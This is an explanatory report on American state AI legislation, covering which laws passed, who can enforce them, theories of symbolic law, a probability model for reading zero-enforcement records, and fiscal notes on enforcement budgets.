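# Symbolic and enforceable AI laws in the American states

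## What AI laws have American states passed, and who can enforce them?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so most legislation specific to AI comes from the states. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, in *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, counted 888 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. More than half of the 888 were from 2024. In 2025, legislators introduced over a thousand AI bills, with at least one in every state.

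The Illinois General Assembly passed one of the earliest AI laws, the *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, in 2019. An employer that has job applicants record video interviews and uses AI to analyze them must first tell the applicants, explain what kinds of characteristics the software evaluates, and get their consent. The employer must also delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. As passed, the act names no agency to check on employers, sets no fine and gives applicants no express right to sue. Such a law may be symbolic, meaning that it mainly declares a value because it is unlikely to be enforced. Many later statutes are more specific about what happens after a breach.

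### What the laws cover

Statutes aimed at private conduct fall into roughly five groups, the largest of which covers deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that never happened. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found that 82, in 38 states, dealt with deepfakes. Of these, 30 cover political advertising, 29 cover sexual images of identifiable people who did not consent, 26 cover sexual images of children and two cover telemarketing, with some overlap. Most of the laws on sexual images punish the person who publishes the picture. A few impose duties on companies. For example, Texas's SB 441, enacted in 2025, requires AI apps and websites to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

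A smaller group of laws covers automated decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, lending and insurance. Illinois returned to the subject in 2024 with HB 3773, which forbids employers that use predictive software from discriminating by race, or by zip code as a stand-in for race. Colorado went much further the same year with an AI Act that covered lending, schooling and health care as well as jobs, but legislators replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect. Other states have not followed Colorado's original model. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a near total collapse of broad protections of that type.

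Chatbots are now the busiest area of state AI lawmaking. California's SB 243, from 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing, friend-like conversation. Operators must tell users they are talking to software whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. According to Brennen, fourteen more chatbot laws passed in the first half of 2026, in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

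Other laws require disclosures about AI. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. A 2024 Utah law required people in regulated occupations to tell customers when they were dealing with AI. *Enacted AI Legislation*, a law-by-law chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, shows that Utah narrowed this requirement a year later to high-risk exchanges, such as those about medical, legal or financial matters.

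Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and state laws define them mainly by the computing power used to train them. Only a few statutes cover them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

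Many of the other laws don't bind private parties. Hayden counted 85 laws on government's own use of AI and on committees and task forces, plus 43 budget laws that include AI funding. Mississippi set up a task force in 2025. Kansas banned state use of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI service, and California requires police departments to disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report. Utah and North Dakota changed their legal definitions of "person" to exclude AI. Some of these laws give agencies firm orders but may give residents no way to enforce them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study centered on North Carolina, notes that a resident may never find out that AI played a part in a decision, even when the agency has followed all of its own rules.

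### How many laws there are

Counts of state AI laws vary widely, mostly because trackers define an AI law differently. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) takes its figures from a broad Vanderbilt University database, which collects AI bills of every kind from state legislative records. It contrasts this database with a tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which includes only bills that apply to private organizations across industries. MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for paying clients, published a total in *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that produced the law-by-law chart, published a narrower count in *The State of State AI* (2025).

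| Count | Period | What it takes in | Bills | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 2025, to August 11 | AI bills of every kind | 1,065 | 219 |
| Brennen | 2025 | AI laws, with data-center laws counted apart | not given | 159 |
| MultiState | 2025 | AI broadly, with self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items | 1,208 | 144 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | 210 | 20 |
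| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | to July 2025 | Private-sector bills that cut across industries | 56 | 6 |

Timing explains little of the gap, because Vanderbilt's total for part of 2025 is already far above MultiState's for the whole year. Bill counts are less reliable than law counts, because New York legislators often introduce the same measure in both chambers, and MultiState counts the two versions as separate bills but as one law.

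MultiState classified 28 of its 144 laws, about a fifth, as imposing a mandate on private developers, which build AI systems, or deployers, which use them in their business. Of the rest, 67 cover deepfakes, 22 bind only public bodies, and 27 contain no mandate. Hayden's share for 2023 through 2025 is lower, at 33 of 276 laws, or 12 percent, spread over 12 states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 laws in 14 states that bear directly or indirectly on private companies over the same three years, which would be about a tenth of Hayden's total.

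These shares are rough and err in both directions. MultiState's detailed list, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), includes a Utah act that only postpones the expiry of an earlier law and a New Mexico act that tells the state nursing board to write standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart includes an Arkansas act on who owns the output of an AI tool. But MultiState files Texas's 72-hour takedown rule under deepfakes, so the fifth omits a real duty on websites. An ordinary criminal ban on sexual deepfakes is also enforceable, though it puts no duty on a company. The shares roughly indicate how much new regulation AI businesses face, but they are a poor measure of how many laws somebody could enforce.

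Businesses still object. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, presents a technology trade association's argument that differing definitions and enforcement standards raise costs for companies that operate across state lines. That can be true even if states have passed only a few dozen laws, because a company with customers in California has to follow California's rules wherever it is based.

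### Who can act on a breach

Legislatures often make the attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, responsible for enforcing AI laws by suing companies in the state's name. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, sets out this process in unusual detail. It gives the AG exclusive authority to enforce a set of bans, for instance on AI built to push people toward suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. After a consumer files a complaint through the AG's website, the AG can demand information about the system, including its purpose, the type of data behind it and its known limitations. If the AG concludes that the company broke the law, the AG must send written notice and wait 60 days. The AG cannot sue if, within that time, the company fixes the problem and certifies in writing that it has done so and changed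 its policies. Otherwise a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. Such a case would be hard to win, because unequal results alone do not prove discrimination under the act and the court starts by presuming that the company took reasonable care.

The 60-day window is a cure period. State privacy laws commonly have one too, usually of 30 days, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025). Cure periods get problems fixed cheaply, but they also mean that an attorney general's enforcement work may not appear in court records.

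Attorneys general can also use older consumer protection laws against companies that lie about their AI. Every state has such a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, often abbreviated UDAP. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) explains that a typical statute lets the attorney general seek court orders against a practice, civil penalties and restitution. Consumers can generally sue too, but nine states limit suits against lenders or insurers, two make losing plaintiffs pay the other side's legal fees, and Mississippi has removed almost all of the right to sue.

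Some states let specialized agencies enforce their AI laws. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine or sue businesses and licensed professionals who fail to disclose their use of AI. California's AB 489 lets the regulators who police medical titles act against AI products that claim to be licensed. In Texas, by contrast, a licensing agency can add its own sanctions only after a violation has been found and the attorney general has made a recommendation.

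States enforce deepfake laws largely through the criminal courts, so local prosecutors mostly decide whether to act. They must prove a case beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring jail as well as a fine. Some election laws carry more unusual penalties. In Minnesota, a candidate whose campaign breaks the deepfake rule forfeits the nomination or the office. A 2025 Arkansas law also lets the attorney general sue developers of image-generation technology. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study that maps 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images, finds that the Arkansas law may not cover an app clearly designed to "undress" people in photographs if nobody has used it yet, though Tennessee's law may.

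A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute without waiting for an official to act. California's chatbot law includes one. New Hampshire's 2025 law on chatbots that steer children toward sex, drugs, self-harm or violence imposes criminal liability and allows suits by the attorney general and the people affected. Texas ruled out private suits under its AI act, and Colorado did the same in its replacement law. Without a private right of action, a law is enforced only if a public office has the staff and inclination to pursue violations.

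Other statutes, like the Illinois interview law, name no enforcer, though a general law may still make them enforceable. California's AB 2013, for example, appoints no one to enforce its rule on training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) predicts that any cases will come under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the attorney general, or private plaintiffs who have lost money or property, to sue over business practices that break other laws. The paper is skeptical that this will lead to much enforcement, because such cases are expensive to bring and state government has little expertise in AI.

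Many of these laws are also new. Legislatures often set the start date a year or more after signing so that companies can prepare. Illinois passed its hiring law in 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's frontier law, from late 2025, starts on January 1, 2027. California's AB 853, which requires large platforms to pass on data about where content came from, phases in over 2027 and 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that the outside audits in Illinois's frontier law begin in 2028. So a law with no cases under it in December 2026 may have been in force for less than a year, or may not have taken effect yet.

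### Where federal law sets limits

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a valid act of Congress overrides a state statute that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) reviewed that year's legislative sessions. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat to funding may still have an effect. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act, six months before the order, he added a statement that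 he would direct agencies to protect the state's federal money if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement.

The First Amendment stops government from punishing most speech, including much false speech, and often from forcing people to speak. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that it protects even speech advocating crime, unless the words are likely to incite imminent lawless action. When Florida and Texas tried to stop social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, opponents promptly went to court. AI laws can raise similar questions, because a fake video of a governor is speech, and so, arguably, are a chatbot's replies and a warning that the state requires a company to print. Texas legislators tried to avoid conflicts with the amendment by adding a clause that forbids reading their act's main chapter to impose any requirement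 that harms free speech. A company facing enforcement by the attorney general could cite that clause against many of the chapter's requirements.

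## How can we tell whether a law is symbolic?

The Illinois interview law looks symbolic because it names no enforcer. Other statutes are harder to judge, such as one with heavy fines that nobody has ever paid. Social scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1960s about what makes a law symbolic, mostly in relation to laws on alcohol and air pollution.

### Where the idea comes from

Joseph Gusfield's *Symbolic Crusade* (1963, second edition 1986) is a sociological study of the American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol and won national Prohibition. Gusfield treated the campaign as a contest for prestige between social groups. Native-born Protestants who didn't drink wanted the law to confirm that their way of life was the respectable one, and its passage did so whether or not anyone else stopped drinking. In *Class Politics and Status Politics*, a passage from the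 book, Gusfield says the meaning of such an act lies in what it signifies to the people taking part.

*The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), by the political scientist Murray Edelman, argues that a new regulatory statute can calm a large, unorganized public that wanted action. The public then stops paying attention, while the well-organized industries under regulation keep pressing the agencies and get most of what they want.

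David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) explains why legislators would pass symbolic laws. Mayhew assumed that members of Congress care above all about re-election, and that they pursue it partly by position-taking, which means publicly announcing views that voters will like. A legislator gets the electoral benefit by voting for a bill or speaking in its favor. The law's later effects matter much less, because few voters will check them.

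A very strict law can also be symbolic. John Dwyer's *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) criticized environmental statutes that no agency could carry out as written. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency must set limits for common pollutants based on health alone, without considering cost. Many of these pollutants do some harm at any concentration, so a literal reading would require a limit of zero, which would mean ending driving and closing every factory. Dwyer thought legislators knew when they voted for such provisions that they were unlikely to be carried out.

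Giovinazzo, in *Defending Overstatement* (2006), agreed that Congress knew it was mandating the impossible but thought the mandate had worked. A milder 1967 law had only encouraged states to set air quality goals, and it achieved little. The 1970 act took away the EPA's excuses for not starting. Once the agency had set a standard, it and the states could consider cost when deciding how to meet the standard. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the EPA could not consider cost when setting the standards themselves.

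Section 112 of the same act turned out differently. It required very strict rules, on short deadlines, for any airborne substance that the EPA listed as hazardous, but left the agency to decide what to list. In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, Graham blames this design for how little regulation followed. An agency has a good reason not to list a pollutant if listing it immediately creates an unworkable duty. A sweeping duty or a frightening penalty in an AI law is therefore weak evidence that anyone will enforce the law.

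### How an unenforced law can still change behavior

Other scholars study expressive effects, which are changes in behavior caused by a law's message rather than its penalties. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) argued that governments can legitimately use legal statements to shift social norms, but should not enact a noble statement that has bad consequences.

*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) describes one way a law could change behavior without penalties. Suppose a country has no custom about which side of the road to drive on. If the government announces "drive on the right," without a fine, each driver will expect the others to keep right and will do the same to avoid a crash. The announcement makes driving on the right a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion.

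McAdams extended the argument to people whose interests conflict. A smoker and a nonsmoker sit near each other in an airport, and each can insist or yield. Insisting is worth 2 if the other person yields. Yielding is worth 1 if the other also yields and 0 if the other insists. If both insist, the embarrassing scene is worth −2 to each. If smokers insist with probability q, a nonsmoker can expect 2 − 4q from insisting and 1 − q from yielding, so yielding is better whenever q is above one third. Where smokers nearly always insist, nonsmokers put up with the smoke, so the custom lasts.

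Now the airport marks a few unpopular seats as no-smoking, again with no fine. Nonsmokers gather there, and few smokers go. People begin to expect a smoker in that section to back down, and once q falls below one third, a nonsmoker is better off objecting. The marked area can then grow.

McAdams and Nadler tested this in laboratory games with the same kind of conflict (*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, 2003). Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a random device had picked the message. However, the games involved no real law, and McAdams never claimed that a law's message matters more than its penalties. Nadler (2017) adds that people's response to a law also depends on the social groups they identify with, so the same message may affect people differently.

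The focal point theory fits some AI laws much better than others. Companies that label AI-made images benefit from using the same format, so a statute that picks one could succeed with little enforcement. A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate has no interest in coordinating with the victim, so an unenforced ban would have to work in some other way, such as by making friends and schools less tolerant of deepfakes.

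### Three different claims

People who call a law symbolic may mean that legislators intended it as a gesture, that nobody enforces it, or that it has no effect. Any of these can be true without the others. Gusfield argued that Prohibition was a gesture, yet federal agents spent more than a decade raiding bars and arresting bootleggers. A no-smoking sign in an airport has an effect even when nobody enforces it. A legislature can also pass a law that it wants enforced when the responsible agency has no staff to do so.

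Intent is harder to establish than effect or enforcement. Sponsors have given reasons for their deepfake bills, but a legislator can be sincerely alarmed and also want credit for acting. To show an effect, researchers need to compare behavior before and after a law, or between states with and without it, and few AI laws are old enough for that. Researchers can check enforcement in budgets, complaint files and court dockets, so it is the most practical basis for calling an AI law symbolic, as long as nobody treats the label as proof of bad faith or failure.

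### Six questions to ask of a statute

Six questions help to show whether a state can enforce an AI law.

1. Is the duty specific? A company's lawyer should be able to tell in advance whether the company is complying. Texas's 72-hour takedown rule for sexual deepfakes comes close. A general duty to use AI responsibly would not.
2. Can anyone see a breach? Any user may notice that a chatbot has failed to identify itself as software. A rejected job applicant cannot see that the employer's software used zip codes as a stand-in for race.
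3. Is there an enforcer with money? The statute has to give the job to someone, and that office needs investigators, lawyers and technical help.
4. Does the penalty bite? What matters is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A $200,000 fine that a violator expects to face one time in fifty has an expected cost of only $4,000, which may be less than the cost of compliance.
5. Can victims sue? If they can, enforcement does not depend on one public office.
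6. Does the law survive in court? A judge can block a statute because it violates the First Amendment or because federal law overrides it, sometimes before anyone has broken it.

The answers affect one another, so they can't be added up into a score. Large fines and a well-funded enforcer achieve little if nobody can detect a breach, and a single court order can block even a well-designed statute. Private suits can make up for an attorney general who lacks money or interest, but only if damages are large enough for a lawyer to take the case.

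The Illinois interview law, as passed, does well on the first question because it sets a clear duty to delete a video within 30 days of a request. It does poorly on most of the others. It names no enforcer, sets no fine and gives no express right to sue, and an applicant may never learn that software analyzed the interview. The Texas AI act is stronger on enforcement, with substantial fines and an enforcer that can demand information. But it bars private suits, and unequal results alone cannot prove discrimination under it.

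### Why zero cases proves little

A law can have no cases under it for at least six reasons other than being symbolic, and each tends to leave its own kind of evidence.

| Why there may be no cases | What else should turn up |
|---|---|
| Companies comply | Required notices and policies on their websites, and few complaints |
| The law took effect recently | Investigations still open, and a similar delay before the first cases under comparable laws |
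| Nobody detects the breaches | Violations that journalists or researchers find and officials missed |
| Companies settle quietly or fix the problem | Warning letters and written assurances in the regulator's files |
| The state uses another law | Consumer protection or licensing cases about the same conduct |
| A court has blocked the law | An injunction, or a promise by the state not to enforce |

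If a law has no enforcement record because most people comply, it is a success. If breaches are going undetected, it fails one of the six questions. Enforcement can also begin suddenly after years without a case. Texas had a law on biometric data, such as face scans, for more than a decade before the state first sued under it.

A simple probability model shows how much weight to give a record with no cases. Suppose cases arrive at random and independently, at an average rate of λ a year. If we divide t years into n short intervals, the chance of a case in each is about λt/n. The chance of no cases in any interval is then about (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals shrink. This is the probability of zero events in the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

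If a state would normally bring two cases a year, the chance of none in three years is e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent. If it would normally bring one case every five years, the chance is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent. After only one year, the figures are 13.5 percent and 82 percent. So three years without a case are strong evidence against the higher rate, but one year is not. If the two rates seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of the lower one rises to about 86 percent after one year without a case and more than 99 percent after three.

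By the same formula, the chance of no cases falls to 5 percent when λt is about 3. Three years without a case are therefore strong evidence against any rate above one case a year. A law that took effect in January 2026 had been in force for about eleven months by early December, so a lack of cases by then would be equally strong evidence only against rates above roughly 3.3 a year. Few state offices would bring that many cases under a single new statute.

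The model depends on several assumptions, and enforcement may break all of them:

- Cases are independent. In practice an attorney general may sue several companies at once. If the average is still two cases a year but they come in batches of four, the chance of three empty years rises from 0.25 percent to about 22 percent.
- The rate is constant from the first day. If investigations take 18 months, three years on the books leave only 18 months in which a case could appear, and the chance of none is about 5 percent.
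- Every enforcement action is visible. Suppose an attorney general pursues two violations a year and nine out of ten companies fix the problem during the cure period. Only 0.2 cases a year will reach a court, so the chance of three empty years is again about 55 percent, even though the office is active.

Choosing λ also requires judgment. The best guide is the number of cases under similar statutes with similar enforcers, but AI laws have few close precedents. Even with good evidence that λ is low, we could not tell from that alone whether the enforcer is idle or companies are obeying the law.

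### Research on state AI policy

Very little research applies these theories to state AI policy. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, the North Carolina study from November 2026, does so most directly, but it covers the state government's own use of AI, not its laws on private companies. The title uses the economist Amartya Sen's terms for formal rules and institutions (*niti*) and for what those institutions deliver to people (*nyaya*). The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before the council's roadmap came out in July 2026 and four afterward. They also coded 49 documents from 19 states, with AI models proposing labels and people checking them.

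Researchers found that North Carolina had mostly set up ways for the government to track its own AI. Agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems, and a 2025 executive order told each Cabinet agency to form an oversight team. State policy also requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but by its own terms the policy creates no enforceable right. People who apply for public benefits can still use the ordinary appeals process, but the researchers found no rule in force that gives them a specific right to learn that AI played a part or to challenge its role.

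North Carolina's criminal law on AI-made sexual images is much more forceful. Making, sharing or possessing such images of identifiable minors is a felony. Under a related provision, a person shown in a realistic AI-made private image can sue for damages and ask a court to order the image destroyed. Across the seven harms the study compared, remedies weakened as responsibility moved from individual offenders to state agencies.

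The study considers three possible explanations for this pattern: symbolic politics, divided authority and limited capacity. Authority is divided because the governor can order agencies to make inventories, but only the legislature can create a right to sue, and two bills with enforcement provisions have sat in committee since 2025. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Capacity could matter because an existing office can compile an inventory, while a complaint system with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. One member recalled that the council had paced some commitments because the people responsible for them were already overwhelmed.

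The researchers conclude that all of these forces can operate together, and they make no claim about officials' intent. Their evidence on capacity has an obvious weakness, because it comes from people explaining the limits of their own plan, and a lack of staff is a more flattering reason than a lack of will. The divided-authority explanation is stronger because anyone can check it against the bill records.

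The study also proposes a test based on the roadmap's deadlines. A public feedback system is due in December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions in March 2027, and a progress report in June 2027. If the state was doing the easier things first, the feedback system should name an office with power to act on complaints, and bills that match the recommendations should advance in the 2027 session. If officials are putting off the hard part, they will restate their promises. In a third possibility, which the study calls "legitimacy before protection" and which comes closest to Edelman's theory, officials would cite the inventories and the roadmap as proof that residents already have protection, or as a reason to wait.

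## Did legislatures budget for enforcement?

A state needs staff to enforce a law, and the first official estimate of how many usually appears in a fiscal note. This is a short document in which government staff estimate what a pending bill would cost or earn the state. The money itself comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, and legislators can pass a bill without appropriating money to enforce it.

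### How staff write a fiscal note

Different offices estimate the cost of bills in different states. In Colorado, nonpartisan legislative employees do it. In Texas, the estimates come from staff of the Legislative Budget Board, a committee of legislative leaders, and in California from staff of the committees that handle spending bills. Virginia uses its Department of Planning and Budget, which answers to the governor. New York has no close equivalent for most bills. Instead, the sponsor's own office writes a line on "fiscal implications" in the memo that promotes the bill.

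The analyst sends the bill to each agency it would affect and asks what new work it would create, how many people that work would take, and whether it would bring in any revenue. If an agency replies that it can absorb the work "within existing resources," it is promising to do so with its current staff and budget. The agency may have spare capacity, or it may have to drop other work.

A high cost estimate from an agency can sink a bill, especially in a tight budget year, and an agency that wants the new powers can help a bill pass by promising to absorb the cost. It is hard to tell whether an estimate is tactical or reflects honest disagreement about the bill. When Colorado was considering its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, the state's courts asked for 7.6 full-time positions and $673,957 in the first year, mostly for probation staff. They had read the bill as covering any work that a computer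 completed without a human. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) rejected the request on the grounds that the definition of AI was narrower and that agencies had until 2026 to check their systems. A year later, the legislature's budget committee gave the courts half a position because probation officers used software that assigned people risk scores.

### Estimates for seven bills

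The table covers the cost of enforcement by the attorney general (AG). It leaves out what other agencies would spend.

| Bill | Subject | Staff and cost | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Discrimination by AI in jobs, lending, health care | No new staff | No appropriation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Replacement for SB 24-205 | 0.4 of a position for one year, $46,190 | Appropriation in the bill |
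| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Bans on certain uses of AI | 12 positions, about $15.1 million over two years before benefits | None in the bill |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier models | 8 positions, $2.2 million in the first year | Governor's budget proposal |
| California AB 853 (2025) | Data on where online content came from | 4 positions, $1.2 million a year | Governor's budget proposal |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | High-risk AI systems | 3 positions, $425,475 a year | None, after a veto |
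| Virginia HB 2554 (2025) | Labels on AI-made content | 2 positions, $281,316 a year | Analysts called for a budget amendment |

Colorado's SB 24-205 and Virginia's HB 2094 both set rules for high-risk AI systems and left enforcement mainly to the attorney general. In Colorado, analysts expected complaints to add only minimally to the AG's work, because the office would rank them alongside other complaints about deceptive business practices and investigate as resources allowed. Virginia's AG asked for two lawyers and a paralegal or investigator, partly because the office would have to develop expertise in AI law, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). The difference between these estimates for similar bills suggests that an estimate depends heavily on how an office chooses to respond.

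In the department's other *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), on the labeling bill, the summary refers to four new employees, but the table and analysis list two. Two is almost certainly right, since it works out to about $141,000 a person, close to the figure for HB 2094. The statement also repeats the point about developing expertise. An office enforcing both laws would have to learn the subject only once, but analysts price each bill as though it were the only one.

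The largest request came from Texas. The Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put the full cost of HB 149, the state's AI act, at $24.9 million over two years, including a state-run program in which companies can test AI systems under relaxed rules. The attorney general's twelve positions would include four lawyers but only one investigator. The office also wanted $4 million a year for outside experts, such as machine learning engineers, to help investigate and testify, which is more than three times the salaries of all twelve employees. About $4.1 million more would go to technology in the first year, including the system for consumer complaints. These are plans for contested lawsuits against well-funded companies, although the attorney general also had an interest in a bigger budget.

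None of these documents gives an expected number of cases. Colorado's analysts came closest, assuming that companies would "abide by the law" and that violations would lead to a "minimal number of new cases." The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) repeats this assumption almost word for word, even though the replacement law imposes quite different duties. The wording looks standard, so it is weak evidence of what anyone expected of either law.

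### Did the money follow?

Colorado's 2024 act came with no appropriation. The 2026 replacement, as amended in the Senate, included $46,190 for the attorney general's office. That pays for a lawyer at 40% time for one year, roughly 830 hours, to consult companies and write rules by January 1, 2027. The position then ends, and the analysts expected the office to handle complaints with its existing staff. From January 2028, the office must also send legislators an annual report on its enforcement actions, without extra money.

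HB 149 made no appropriation either. The Texas analysts added that agencies would not have to carry it out unless legislators specifically provided the money. This would excuse the AG from building the complaint system, for example, but would not remove the power to sue. Such money belonged in the state's two-year budget, which can include funds that depend on another bill becoming law. The Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Summary of Conference Committee Report for Senate Bill 1* (2025) describes $8.5 billion in conditional funds of this kind for schools. The $24.9 million for HB 149 is therefore an estimate of the act's cost, not its budget.

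Virginia never had to budget for enforcing HB 2094. The governor vetoed the bill, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, 2025, according to VPAP's *High-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a bill history from a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. Even if the bill had become law, it would have needed no money at first and could have looked free, because it would not have taken effect until July 2026, after the current budget ended.

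The cost of California's frontier-model law, SB 53, changed as the bill changed. The August 2025 version would have had the attorney general receive reports of serious safety incidents and seek fines of up to $10 million. The state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, wanted eight more staff for this work, at about $2 million a year. It told the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) that it could carry out the bill only with extra funding.

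In September, legislators assigned the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, dropped a requirement for outside audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. The revised analysis, in a floor document from the California Legislature (2025), listed the Justice Department's cost as unknown, depending largely on whether the attorney general brought cases. If the department hired staff for those cases, the cost might start in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Office of Emergency Services might need millions a year.

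The governor's budget for the year starting in July 2026 nearly reversed those proportions. It proposed $2.2 million and eight positions for the Justice Department, the same number as before it lost the reporting job, and $618,000 and two positions for the emergency office. The department may expect to spend more time on enforcement, or it may have kept its original request. By comparison, the same budget sought $668,000 and three positions to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists all of these items with a staff recommendation to "hold open," which postpones the decision, so the California figures are only requests. Even if legislators approved them in full, the money would start six months after SB 53 took effect.

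### Forecasts for new crimes

The two content bills in the table, AB 853 and HB 2554, put duties on companies. Most deepfake laws create or extend crimes, and analysts estimate the cost of these laws differently. They find a similar existing offense, such as sharing private sexual images without consent, and count recent convictions. They then estimate how many convictions the new law would add, what share of offenders would go to prison, and for how long. Colorado law requires its analysts to make this kind of comparison with an existing offense.

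Suppose, with invented figures, that a state convicts 40 people a year of the older offense and analysts expect a deepfake ban to add 10 percent, or four convictions a year. If one in four of those convicted goes to prison for two years, the state will eventually hold two more prisoners at any time, too few to need another cell block or guard. Analysts would probably report little or no cost.

Such an estimate mostly covers prisons, courts and public defenders. It may leave out the detective who traces an anonymous account or the local prosecutor who must prove who made an image, since cities and counties usually pay for them. The comparison with past convictions for an older crime can also mislead, because those convictions depend on how often victims reported the crime and how hard the police tried, and because AI tools have made fake images much easier to produce than real ones are to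 obtain. When the data are too thin to estimate prison costs, Virginia's budget law requires the state's sentencing commission to enter a minimum of $50,000. Prosecutors' actual cases under the deepfake laws are a better guide than any of these figures.

### Does "no fiscal impact" mean no intent to enforce?

A fiscal note with no new money does not necessarily mean that a law is symbolic. Colorado's broad 2024 act may seem symbolic because it came with no money for enforcement, but there are three ordinary reasons why a state might plan to enforce a law without new money.

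First, attorneys general already have consumer protection lawyers. A violation of Colorado's act was a deceptive trade practice, so the same lawyers could have enforced it with their existing procedures. An office might also put a test case against one large company ahead of older work without changing its budget. But the office's lawyers also have to handle every other kind of complaint, and AI cases can be unusually expensive. If the Texas estimate of $4 million a year for experts is roughly right, an office that takes on the work without new money may bring only cases that need no technical evidence, such as a missing notice.

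Second, penalties can pay for cases. Colorado allows up to $20,000 per violation, and the money doesn't count toward the state's constitutional limit on revenue. Virginia's proposed three-person team would cover its $425,475 cost with 22 penalties of that size a year. One case with many affected customers could bring in that much if a court counted each customer as a violation. But an office can't hire staff with penalties it hasn't won yet, and the Colorado and Texas analysts both declined to forecast any. Cure periods also reduce this income. Under Colorado's replacement, a company that fixes a violation within 60 days generally owes no penalty.

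California's AB 853 positions would be funded from the state's Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalty money for consumer protection work. The state also borrowed $280 million from that fund over two years to support its general budget. According to the Senate committee's agenda, the fund's balance is projected to fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027, with repayment planned for around 2027–28 but no binding date. Without new penalties or repayment, $1.9 million could barely fund the AB 853 team for a second year.

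Third, when injured people can sue, the state's main cost is the courts. California Assembly analysts put the cost of running a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour. A law with a strong private right of action could therefore cost the state little and violators a lot. This explanation doesn't apply to Colorado's act, which left enforcement to the AG and local district attorneys. Virginia's labeling bill would have let people sue, yet the AG still wanted two employees.

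A zero in a fiscal note is weak evidence that legislators did not intend a law to be enforced. The evidence is much stronger when an agency has said that it cannot do the work without more money and legislators then fail to provide it. The California Justice Department made such a statement about SB 53, so whether legislators provided the money is a fair test of that law. A large estimate is also weak evidence of intent, because it shows what an agency asked for but not whether legislators agreed.

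### How accurate are the notes?

Fiscal notes can change quickly. An earlier *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) from the Texas board put the original version of HB 149 at $27.9 million over two years, $3 million more than the final note. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) first estimated Colorado's replacement at $100,403 and 0.8 of a position. Two days later, after committee amendments, both figures had fallen by about half. The analysts had labeled the first estimate preliminary because they were short of time.

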